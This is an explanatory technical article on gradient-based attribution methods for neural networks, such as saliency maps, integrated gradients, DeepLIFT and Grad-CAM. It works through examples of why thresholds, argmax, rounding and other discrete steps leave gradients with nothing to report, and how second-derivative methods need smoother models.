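# Gradient-based explanation of neural networks and the discrete steps that block it

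## How do gradients explain what a neural network did?

Gradient-based explanation is a family of methods for finding out which parts of an input led a neural network to a particular output. The methods calculate how fast the output changes as each input value changes, and turn those rates of change into scores. An eye specialist can use the scores to see which spots on a retinal photograph raised a predicted disease grade, and a developer can use them to see which words in a question decided how a model classified it. The methods require a model that can be differentiated from input to output. Many systems now in use contain a discrete step, an operation whose output jumps or comes from a list, such as a threshold, a table lookup or a branch in a program. The derivative at such a step is zero or does not exist, which blocks gradient-based explanation.

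### The gradient and the chain rule

A neural network is a function that consists of simpler functions, each feeding the next. The input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The first layer computes weighted sums of these numbers and bends each sum with a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on up to the last layer, which yields the output, often one score for each class the network can recognise. For a network with $L$ layers,

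$$F(x) = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x))\dots)$$

The multipliers in the sums are the network's weights, and training sets their values. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of an output with respect to each input or internal value. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that value changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. The chain rule gives the gradient of a function inside another function by differentiating each function separately and multiplying the results.

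Suppose a toy network has two inputs and two steps. The first step is $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -2$. The second is $y = z^2$, which is rarely used as an activation function but keeps the arithmetic short. With inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the first step gives $z = 4$ and the second gives $y = 16$. To find the gradient, we work backwards from the output. The slope of the second step is $2z = 8$, and the slopes of the first step are 3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. Multiplying these gives a gradient of $8 \times 3 = 24$ for $x_1$ and $8 \times (-2) = -16$ for $x_2$. As a check, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 increases $y$ from 16 to 16.2409, a rise of about $24 \times 0.01$.

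In a real network, an input affects the output through many paths, and the derivative is the sum of their contributions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives each path's contribution as the product of all the weights and activation slopes along it. A deep network has too many paths to list, but backpropagation computes the same sum without listing them. It runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values. Then it starts at the output with 1 (the derivative of the output with respect to itself) and moves back one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's local derivatives and adding wherever paths meet. This backward passing of derivatives is called gradient flow. Seppo Linnainmaa introduced the procedure in his 1970 master's thesis, and a 1986 paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart,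 Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it central to neural network research.

Most gradients are computed for training and are taken with respect to the weights. In the toy network, the same backward pass gives $8 \times x_1 = 16$ for $w_1$ and $8 \times x_2 = 8$ for $w_2$. Training takes such derivatives of an error measure over many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Explanation keeps the weights of a finished network fixed and, for one input, differentiates an output with respect to the input values or the values inside the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) drew this contrast in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they used backpropagation to compute gradients with respect to a trained classifier's input images.

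### Sensitivity and contribution

An attribution is a score for each input or component that states its contribution to one output. The oldest recipe in common use takes the gradient almost as it comes. If $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $x_i$ is a pixel, the saliency of the pixel is

$$\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan and colleagues argued for using the gradient by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the gradient. For colour images, they kept the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. David Baehrens and colleagues had already used derivatives in 2010 to explain the decisions of Bayesian classifiers.

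A high saliency score means that a small change to a pixel would change the class score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to a fair extent they did. Combined with colour-based segmentation, the maps located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with an error of 46.4%, though the network had been trained only on image labels. The winning system, which was trained with object positions, had an error of 29.9%. The maps look speckled, and Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, call this visual noise the major challenge with saliency maps.

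Sensitivity differs from contribution, however, as an example from Ancona and colleagues shows. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so the next dollar would earn more in the second. But if the person has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second for \$10,000. These amounts show where the money came from, and they rank the investments in the opposite order from the gradient.

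Multiplying the gradient by the input produces that pair:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if one set the input to zero. The estimate is signed, so it can show evidence against a class as well as for it. It is exact for a linear model, but for any other model it extrapolates from the slope at one point and can be well off. In the toy network it gives $2 \times 24 = 48$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times (-16) = -16$ for $x_2$. These sum to 32, twice the output of 16, because the square is steeper at the input than anywhere between zero and the input.

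### When the slope is zero

A worse failure occurs when the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one input and one ReLU:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

At $x = 0$, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so $F = 0$. As $x$ increases, $F$ rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$. Beyond that point, the ReLU receives a negative number and returns 0, so $F$ stays at 1. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, and because $x$ is the only input, the whole change must be attributed to it. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so saliency gives 0 and gradient times input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$.

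This is called saturation, and it also occurs outside toy examples. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. In the sequence they show, gradient times input misses the GATA pattern entirely, while their own method, DeepLIFT, finds both. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and that difference can be large even where the slope is zero.

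Both remedies for saturation, DeepLIFT and the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, measure attribution against a reference input called a baseline. For images, the baseline is often a black picture, and for text, it is often a list of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. The reasoning is that to say something caused an outcome, we must compare that outcome with what would have happened if the cause were absent, and the baseline represents that absence.

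Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ in a straight line, takes the gradient at every point on the way, averages, and multiplies by the distance each input has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the saturation example the baseline is 0 and the path runs through $x = 2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is ½. The distance is 2. The attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$, exactly the rise in the output. (A reader who looks up the same example in Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), *Integrated Decision Gradients*, will find the value 2 there, which is a slip.)

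The match between attribution and rise is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

so long as the function has no jumps. In the toy network with the square, a baseline of zero gives 24 for $x_1$ and −8 for $x_2$, which sum to 16 as they should. The score therefore makes a stronger claim than the earlier ones do. It is this input's share of the change in output between the baseline and the actual input, in a ledger that balances.

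Attributions can add up to the full change in output and still divide the credit in more than one way. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. A rival method from game theory switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, averages over the orders, and gives each input half. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". The attributions also depend on the baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel measured against a black baseline gets zero attribution, however much it affected the output.

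DeepLIFT gets past flat regions in a single backward pass, without averaging gradients as integrated gradients does. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT applies the chain rule to finite differences, but the rule holds for true derivatives and not, in general, for finite differences. As a result, two networks that compute the same function for every input can receive different DeepLIFT scores because their internal wiring differs, whereas integrated gradients depends only on the function. Ancona and colleagues found that in practice the two methods mostly agree closely, except in networks that multiply internal values by one another.

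In practice, people approximate the integral by adding up gradients computed at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct sum, though a translation network they examined needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness determines what the attributions should add up to, so if they don't, more points are needed. When the researchers applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the attributions were concentrated on lesions in the retina. They also tested a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. It treated the phrase "how many" as evidence for a numeric answer, as expected, but it also treated the name "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no answer, which exposed an accident of the training data.

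### Looking inside the network

The gradient need not go all the way back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer of an image network. Such a layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which has high values wherever some visual pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM first measures how much each map $A^k$ matters for a class $c$ by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the map's $Z$ cells:

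$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds the maps together with these averages as weights and discards whatever comes out negative:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, stretched over the image. A bright cell means that its region contains patterns that raise the class's score. The map does not show the importance of single pixels, and the cells' values do not sum to a meaningful total.

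Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Later layers respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones don't preserve where things are in the picture. Grad-CAM discards negative values because those cells probably belong to another class. The resulting maps distinguish between classes. For a picture of a cat and a dog, pixel-level gradient methods tend to produce nearly the same map for either animal, whereas Grad-CAM highlights the chosen one. On ImageNet, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps missed the object in 56.51% of cases, compared with 61.12% for boxes from plain gradients on the same network. An earlier technique, class activation mapping, produced similar maps but only worked on networks with a special final stage. Grad-CAM works on existing networks without retraining, and $y^c$ can be a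 word in a caption or an answer to a question, provided that it is differentiable.

### One backward pass

Much of the appeal of these methods is that they need little computation. Changing each pixel of a 100 by 100 picture in turn and rerunning the network takes 10,000 extra runs, and Ancona and colleagues mention one method of this kind that needs up to hours for a single image. Backpropagation computes all 10,000 derivatives in one backward pass. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing the full gradient of one output takes less than six times as much computation as running the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. Even integrated gradients with 300 points takes only as much computation as 600 to 900 runs. The main demand is on memory, since the backward pass needs the intermediate values of the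 forward pass.

The advantage depends on having many inputs and few outputs, because each output needs its own backward pass. A classifier with thousands of input pixels and one class score of interest meets this condition. However, a gradient method infers how the output would change if a pixel were blanked out, rather than measuring the change by rerunning the network, and researchers disagree about how far to trust that inference.

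Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers but now use them more widely. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers also apply the same techniques to internal components, such as single neurons, and to training examples, to learn which of them shaped a model's behaviour. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use integrated gradients to change what language models do. They take a prompt with a preferred answer and a dispreferred one, and attribute the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities to the prompt's tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes. They use the three tokens that most strongly favour each answer to construct a correction, which they add to the model's internal values as it generates text.

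Nguyen and colleagues chose integrated gradients over the plain gradient because of saturation, in which the gradient of a confident model can be small even for a token that determined its output. Five points on the path were enough in their tests on text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, the correction improved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by 13.22%. That figure reflects the whole procedure, so they also tested the attributions more directly by deleting tokens. When they removed the tokens with the most negative scores, the model's preference for the better answer rose substantially, and when they removed the most positive ones, it fell. Both answers were fixed texts that the model only had to score, so every step from the tokens' numerical representations to the difference in log-probabilities was differentiable.

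## Why does a discrete step leave the gradient with nothing to report?

A model with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and one threshold is enough to show the problem:

$$F(a,b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 3a + b > 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the baseline (0, 0), $3a + b$ is 0 and the model returns 0. At the input (1, 1), the sum is 4 and the model returns 1. A complete attribution would divide that change of 1 between $a$ and $b$.

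Raising $a$ from 1 to 1.01 moves the sum from 4 to 4.03, and the output stays at 1. The same happens everywhere except on the line $3a + b = 2$, so both partial derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Saliency and gradient times input therefore give both inputs a score of zero. Integrated gradients coped with the flat stretch in the ReLU example because the function had a slope earlier on the path, but the threshold has no slope anywhere. The path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum is $4\alpha$, and the output switches from 0 to 1 at $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The derivative is zero before and after the switch, and a single point has no width, so it adds nothing to the integral:

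$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \mathrm{IG}_b = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 0 \, d\alpha = 0$$

The attributions sum to 0 although the output changed by 1, so completeness fails. When the sum falls short, the usual fix is to compute the gradient at more points. This closes the gap in a smooth network, but here the sum is 0 with either 300 points or 3 million. A gap that stays the same suggests that the path contains a jump, or a rise so steep that it falls between the points.

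The two zero gradients also don't show that the inputs affect the output differently. Setting only $a$ to 1 brings the sum to 3 and switches the output on, while setting only $b$ to 1 brings it to 1 and leaves the output off. Whichever input changes first, the output switches when $a$ changes. The game-theoretic method that switches inputs one at a time therefore attributes the whole change to $a$ and none to $b$. That split is sensible, but a smooth replacement for the threshold can lead to a different one.

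Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to meet a condition they call sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in only one value and produce different outputs, that value must receive a nonzero score. If the baseline moves to (0, 1), only $a$ differs from the input (1, 1), and the output still goes from 0 to 1, yet integrated gradients gives $a$ a score of zero. The method therefore violates sensitivity on a threshold, just as the plain gradient does under saturation.

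### One zero in the chain

In a larger model, the threshold sits somewhere in the middle. Suppose that the early layers turn an input $x$ into a number $z = g(x)$, a threshold turns $z$ into $t = h(z)$, and the later layers turn $t$ into the output $y = k(t)$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = k'(t) \cdot h'(z) \cdot g'(x) = k'(t) \cdot 0 \cdot g'(x) = 0$$

The product is zero however large the other factors are. Backpropagation starts at the output, multiplies the derivative computed so far by zero at the threshold, and passes zero to everything further back. The early layers may respond strongly to $x$, and $x$ may have determined the output, but the gradient with respect to $x$ is still zero. This also hampers training, because the weights before the threshold receive a derivative of zero and do not change.

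The step does not affect derivatives between the threshold and the output. If $y = 10t$, the derivative of $y$ with respect to $t$ is 10, which correctly shows that $t$ matters. But the gradient cannot show which inputs set $t$.

An all-zero result at least looks suspicious. The result is more misleading when one input also bypasses the threshold. Let $t$ be the output of the threshold on $3a + b$, and let $y = 10t + 0.5a$. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), $y$ rises from 0 to 10.5. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. These scores look plausible because they have the right sign and order, but they account for less than a twentieth of the change. The missing 10 is the height of the jump. In general, when a function is smooth between its jumps, the attributions fall short of the full change by the sum of the jumps along the path. One extension of integrated gradients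 adds those jumps back to the attributions.

Ordinary image classifiers also contain a discrete step. They pick the class with the highest score using argmax, which returns the position of the largest number in a list. Argmax causes no trouble for the usual methods because it comes last, and those methods differentiate the class score, which the network computes just before it. The result is an explanation of the score, not of the decision. The methods can't avoid argmax this way when the model uses its result in further computation.

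### Four ways to lose a derivative

People call all of these steps "non-differentiable", but the word covers four failures that have different causes and that automatic differentiation software handles differently.

The most common failure is a derivative that exists and equals zero. The threshold's derivative is zero on either side of its jump, and so is rounding's. For example, 2.30 and 2.31 both round to 2, so zero correctly describes how fast the output changes between them. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the guide to differentiation in a widely used neural network library, lists the library's rules in order, and the first is to use the true gradient wherever one exists. Differentiating a rounding step this way gives zero without a warning.

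The derivative is undefined at the jump itself, because the ratio of the change in output to the change in input does not settle on one number. Suppose that $3a + b$ is exactly 2, so that the output is 0. Raising the sum by 0.01 raises the output by 1, a ratio of 100. Raising it by 0.0001 gives a ratio of 10,000, and the ratio keeps growing as the increase shrinks. Lowering the sum gives a ratio of 0. PyTorch handles such points by continuity, using the value that the gradient approaches at neighbouring points. If several values are possible, it picks one arbitrarily. For the threshold, this rule gives zero, because the slope is zero on both sides, so the gradient does not distinguish the one point where the output changes from any other. The same rule gives the square root an infinite gradient at 0. Where a function has no value at all, the gradient is arbitrary. Most functions return "not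 a number" as the gradient, but some, such as the logarithm at −1, return another value for speed.

Sometimes the input has no continuous scale. A language model receives each token as an identifier, a whole number that marks its place in a vocabulary list. There is no word between numbers 1,204 and 1,205, and the two neighbours may have nothing to do with each other. Categories such as a blood group have the same problem. A derivative needs steps that shrink towards zero, and no such steps exist here. The libraries mostly refuse the request:

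- TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* shows a warning followed by the value `None`, which stands for the absence of a gradient.
- PyTorch stops with an error, as a user found in the forum thread *Don't understand why only Tensors of floating point dtype can require gradients*.
- JAX, another library for numerical computing, does not differentiate whole-number inputs by default. If the user insists, it returns a placeholder of a special empty type.

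A common workaround for words is to use the gradient with respect to their embeddings. The first layer of a language model looks up each word's identifier in a table and retrieves its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. These numbers vary continuously, so the gradient with respect to them exists, and adding up the scores of one word's numbers gives a score for the word. But a small change to an embedding rarely produces the embedding of another word, so the score describes how the model responds to values between words, which don't correspond to any actual text.

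Finally, a step can run in code that the software cannot follow. TensorFlow records each operation as it runs and later goes through the record backwards, so any part of the calculation done elsewhere is missing from the record. In the guide's example, a program squares the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in TensorFlow, averages columns in NumPy (a separate library for numerical work), and finishes the average in TensorFlow. The function is smooth and its gradient is half of each number, but TensorFlow returns `None`. Stored values can have the same effect. If a program adds $x_0 = 3$ to a stored variable that holds 0 and then squares the variable, the derivative with respect to $x_0$ is 6. TensorFlow again returns `None`, because it reads only the variable's current value and not how that value was computed.

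A missing derivative rule can also block the gradient at a step inside the library. TensorFlow's function for adjusting an image's contrast could have a gradient, but nobody had programmed it when the guide was written, so requesting it raises an error. A programmer can supply a missing rule, and JAX provides a way to do so for calls to outside solvers and simulators. This doesn't help with the threshold, because its rule is already correct and gives zero.

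Branches in a program combine several of these failures. In another of TensorFlow's examples, a program returns $v_0$ if $x$ is positive and $v_1^2$ otherwise, with $v_0 = v_1 = 2$ and $x = 1$. The gradient is 1 for $v_0$, which the program used, and `None` for the unused $v_1$. It is also `None` for $x$, although lowering $x$ past zero would change the result from 2 to 4. PyTorch follows the same principle, described in its guide as "what you run is what you differentiate", so the gradient covers the branch that ran but not the condition that selected it.

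The distinction between `None` and zero is worth keeping because `None` shows that a connection is missing, but TensorFlow has a setting that replaces `None` with zeros. With that setting on, a user can't tell from the attribution map whether a zero means that the input has no effect, that it acts through a flat step, or that the software failed to record its connection to the output.

### What integrated gradients requires

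The threshold appears to contradict a published theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues state that completeness holds for any function that is "differentiable almost everywhere". This allows exceptions as long as they have no total length on a line, or no area in a plane. The threshold meets this condition because its derivative fails to exist only on the line $3a + b = 2$, which has no area. Yet its attributions sum to 0, when completeness requires them to sum to 1.

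The researchers state the missing condition in a footnote. The function must be continuous everywhere, and the points where its partial derivatives are discontinuous must form a set of zero volume. Continuity rules out the threshold. The researchers add that networks built from sigmoids (smooth S-shaped activation functions), ReLUs and pooling operations satisfy the condition. That claim is right for practical purposes, but the theorem is not quite true even with the footnote.

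The counterexample is the Cantor function, which Georg Cantor described in the 1880s. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and one builds it in stages. On the middle third of the interval, it has the constant value ½. On the middle third of the left remaining piece it is ¼, and on the middle third of the right remaining piece it is ¾. The construction continues in the same way inside every piece that is left. The lengths of the flat stretches add up to

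$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{9} + \frac{4}{27} + \dots = 1$$

so they fill the whole interval, apart from a set of points with no length. The function has no jumps, because the steps between neighbouring flat stretches become as small as one likes. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the exceptions take up no room, as the footnote demands. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, integrated gradients gives 0 for a function that has risen by 1. The failure is the same as with the threshold, except that the rise is spread over infinitely many points.

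Absolute continuity excludes both functions. The condition applies to the model's output along the path, $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. The function $g$ is absolutely continuous if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that over any finite collection of separate intervals with a total length below $\delta$, the absolute changes in $g$ sum to less than $\varepsilon$. This means $g$ cannot change substantially over a negligible length of the path. The threshold fails this condition because it makes its full change across an arbitrarily short interval. The Cantor function fails because it makes its entire rise of 1 across the intervals that remain after $n$ stages of its construction, and their total length, $(2/3)^n$, shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

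A theorem of Henri Lebesgue connects this property to completeness. If $g$ is absolutely continuous, it has a derivative almost everywhere, and integrating that derivative gives back the full change, $g(1) - g(0)$. The remaining step is the chain rule, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set it out:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

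Sarpong and Commey require the function to be differentiable on the path, with an integrable gradient. This is enough for completeness but would strictly exclude ReLU networks, so they require differentiability only "almost everywhere along the path". The function must then also be continuous, or the relaxed condition would admit a threshold function. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, require the model to be continuous and piecewise differentiable, which is easier to check. Such a model is absolutely continuous along any straight path if it has finitely many well-behaved pieces.

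The middle step of the derivation also requires the model to be differentiable at almost every point of the path, not just at almost every point of the input space. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show the difference with $\max(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The function is differentiable except on the line $x_1 = x_2$, which has no area. But the whole path lies on that line, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere along it and integrated gradients is undefined, even though the output rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

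### Kinks and jumps

A ReLU also has no derivative at zero, but gradient-based explanation still works on ReLU networks because the ReLU has a kink there, where the slope changes abruptly, rather than a jump, where the value does. In the lecture slides *Optimization for ML*, Royer lists the ReLU and the threshold together as nonsmooth functions and reminds readers that nonsmooth does not mean discontinuous. The slopes on the two sides of a kink differ, but both are finite, so integrating the gradient along a path loses nothing by skipping the point between them.

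Max-pooling passes for the same reason. It divides a feature map into small patches and keeps the largest value in each. The slope is 1 for that value and 0 for the others. When one value overtakes another, the slope of 1 moves to the new largest value, but the two values are equal at that moment, so the output does not jump. Argmax returns the position of the largest value, which can jump. If the values 0.51 and 0.49 gradually change to 0.49 and 0.51, the maximum falls to 0.50 and rises back to 0.51, while its position jumps from 1 to 2.

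Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, consider networks whose layers are either real-analytic functions or maxima. A real-analytic function equals its own power series around each point, so it can be differentiated any number of times. In such a network, the box of inputs between the baseline and the input splits into an open region where the network is real-analytic and a boundary that contains the kinks and has zero volume. Integrated gradients is then safe as long as no stretch of the path lies on the boundary.

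According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, this broad class includes fully connected and residual layers, the common activation functions, and softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Maxima need no separate treatment, because $\max(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) + y$. Unlike a threshold, each layer can stretch distances within a bounded box by at most some fixed factor, so the same is true of the whole network. This makes the network absolutely continuous along the path. If the factor for the path is $K$, the output changes by at most $K\delta$ in total over intervals whose lengths add up to $\delta$.

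Lundstrom and colleagues prove that kinks, such as those in ReLUs and maxima, can still make the attributions change disproportionately when the input changes slightly. For example, when a model outputs the maximum of its two inputs and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1.01 to $x_1$ at (1.01, 1), but to $x_2$ at (1, 1.01). The output is the same at both points.

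At the tie, (1, 1), the attributions depend on how the function is programmed. At a convex kink, PyTorch takes the smallest of the admissible slopes. For the maximum, that is ½ for each input, so the attributions are ½ and ½. For a ReLU at zero, it is 0. If the program computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, the gradient is therefore 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and the attributions are 0 and 1. Both pairs satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients is guaranteed to depend only on the function, not on its implementation, but this guarantee does not hold where the derivative does not exist.

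Some discrete steps let part of the gradient through, which makes their failures easy to miss. Top-k keeps the $k$ largest values in a list and sets the rest to zero. Let $k = 1$, and let the output be the first entry of the result plus five times the second. As the input $(x_1, x_2)$ moves from a baseline of (1, 0) to (1, 2), the output stays at 1 until $x_2$ passes $x_1$, then jumps to 5 and rises steadily to 10. Integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a score of 5 and $x_1$ a score of 0. These scores account for the rise from 5 to 10 but not for the jump.

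A branch can be harmless. The instruction "if $z$ is positive, return $z$, otherwise return 0" is a ReLU, and ignoring the condition when computing the gradient loses nothing, because both branches give 0 at $z = 0$. Random choices are the hardest to handle. A single draw doesn't depend on the probabilities alone, and PyTorch raises an error in the backward pass for non-deterministic functions. The same problem arises whenever a language model samples its text.

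The table shows each operation's first derivative and whether its output can jump. Second derivatives are a stricter test, and even the ReLU fails it.

| Operation | First derivative | Can the output jump? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 above zero, 0 below; undefined at zero, where software uses 0 | No |
| Softmax | Exists everywhere; very small when one probability is close to 1 | No |
| Max-pooling | 1 for the largest value, 0 for the others; undefined at ties | No |
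| Argmax | 0 while the same entry leads; undefined when the lead changes | Yes |
| Threshold | 0 on both sides; undefined at the threshold | Yes |
| Rounding | 0 between switching points; undefined at them | Yes |
| Top-k (others set to zero) | 1 for values kept, 0 for values dropped; undefined when the selection changes | Yes |
| Sampling | None with respect to the probabilities for a single draw | Yes |
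| Table lookup | 1 for the entry retrieved, 0 for other entries; none for the index | Yes, when the index changes |
| If-branch | The derivative of the branch that ran; none through the condition | Only if the branches disagree at the switch |

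## Why do second and higher derivatives need a smoother model?

An attribution gives each input its own score, which cannot show how inputs act together. A yield sign tells a driver to stop if a car is coming and to drive on if the road is empty, so neither the sign nor the car settles the matter alone. Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, use this example to introduce interaction effects. An interaction effect measures how far the effect of one input depends on the value of another. They define it as a mixed partial derivative, which means differentiating the output with respect to one input and then differentiating the result with respect to the other:

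$$IE_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

In their function $F = x_1\sin(x_2) + \cos(x_3)$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\sin(x_2)$. Differentiating that with respect to $x_2$ gives the interaction effect, $\cos(x_2)$. At $x_2 = 0$ this effect is 1, so raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the slope for $x_1$ from 0 to about 0.1. At $x_2 = \pi/2$ the effect is 0, although the two inputs interact at almost every other point. The derivative with respect to $x_3$ is $-\sin(x_3)$, which contains neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$, so $x_3$ doesn't interact with either of them. Differentiating twice with respect to $x_3$ gives $-\cos(x_3)$, which is the curvature in $x_3$ alone and not an interaction.

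The Hessian collects all the second derivatives in one matrix, with the interaction effects off the diagonal. Software computes a row of it by backpropagating through the calculation that produced the gradient, so that calculation must be differentiable too. In the toy network with the square, $y = (3x_1 - 2x_2)^2$, the slope for $x_1$ is $6(3x_1 - 2x_2)$, which changes smoothly with $x_2$, and the interaction effect is −12 everywhere.

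### Why a ReLU network has a Hessian of zero

Now take $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Starting from (0, 0), raising either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, while raising both brings it to 1. First-order attribution works for this function, since integrated gradients gives each input ½.

The Hessian, however, is zero on both sides of the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and undefined on it. The slope is a threshold function, 0 below the line and 1 above it, so differentiating it loses the jump.

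The same happens in a full-sized network. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each one, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, as *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points out. Averaging the Hessians at many nearby inputs doesn't help, because they are all zero. The same is true of the raw class scores, the neurons inside the network and the output of a regression model. A network can therefore satisfy every condition for integrated gradients and still have no interaction effects to compute.

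### Smoothing every neuron

One repair replaces each ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that approximates it:

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve instead of jumping. A larger $\beta$ brings the function closer to the ReLU and concentrates the curvature in a narrower band around zero. If softplus replaces the ReLU in the example, the interaction effect at (1, 1) is 0.20 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.0005 for $\beta = 10$. The Hessian at a single point therefore depends heavily on the user's choice of $\beta$.

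Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, reduce this dependence by integrating. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to its own result. The score $\phi_i$ that integrated gradients gives to input $i$ is a function of all the inputs, so the same procedure can attribute that score to input $j$. For two different inputs this works out as

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

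where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positions on the two paths. The entries $\Gamma_{ij}$ sum to the change in output from the baseline. The diagonal entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ is the part of $\phi_i$ that remains after subtracting the interactions of input $i$, and Janizek and colleagues call it the main effect.

For the example with a softplus parameter of 10, the interaction $\Gamma_{12}$ is about 0.17, and it settles at 0.173 as the softplus approaches the ReLU. It survives because the first-order score is curved even for the original ReLU. Above the line, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the score

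$$\phi_1 = x_1\left(1 - \frac{1}{x_1 + x_2}\right)$$

which varies smoothly with $x_2$. Averaging along the path has turned the jump in the slope into a curve. Software misses that curve because each of the gradients it adds up is constant nearby. Softplus gives these gradients a derivative again.

The split between main effects and interactions is debatable, though. Neither input changes the output on its own, yet each receives a main effect of 0.33. Similarly, for the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, all four entries of the matrix are ¼, so half of a purely joint effect appears on the diagonal.

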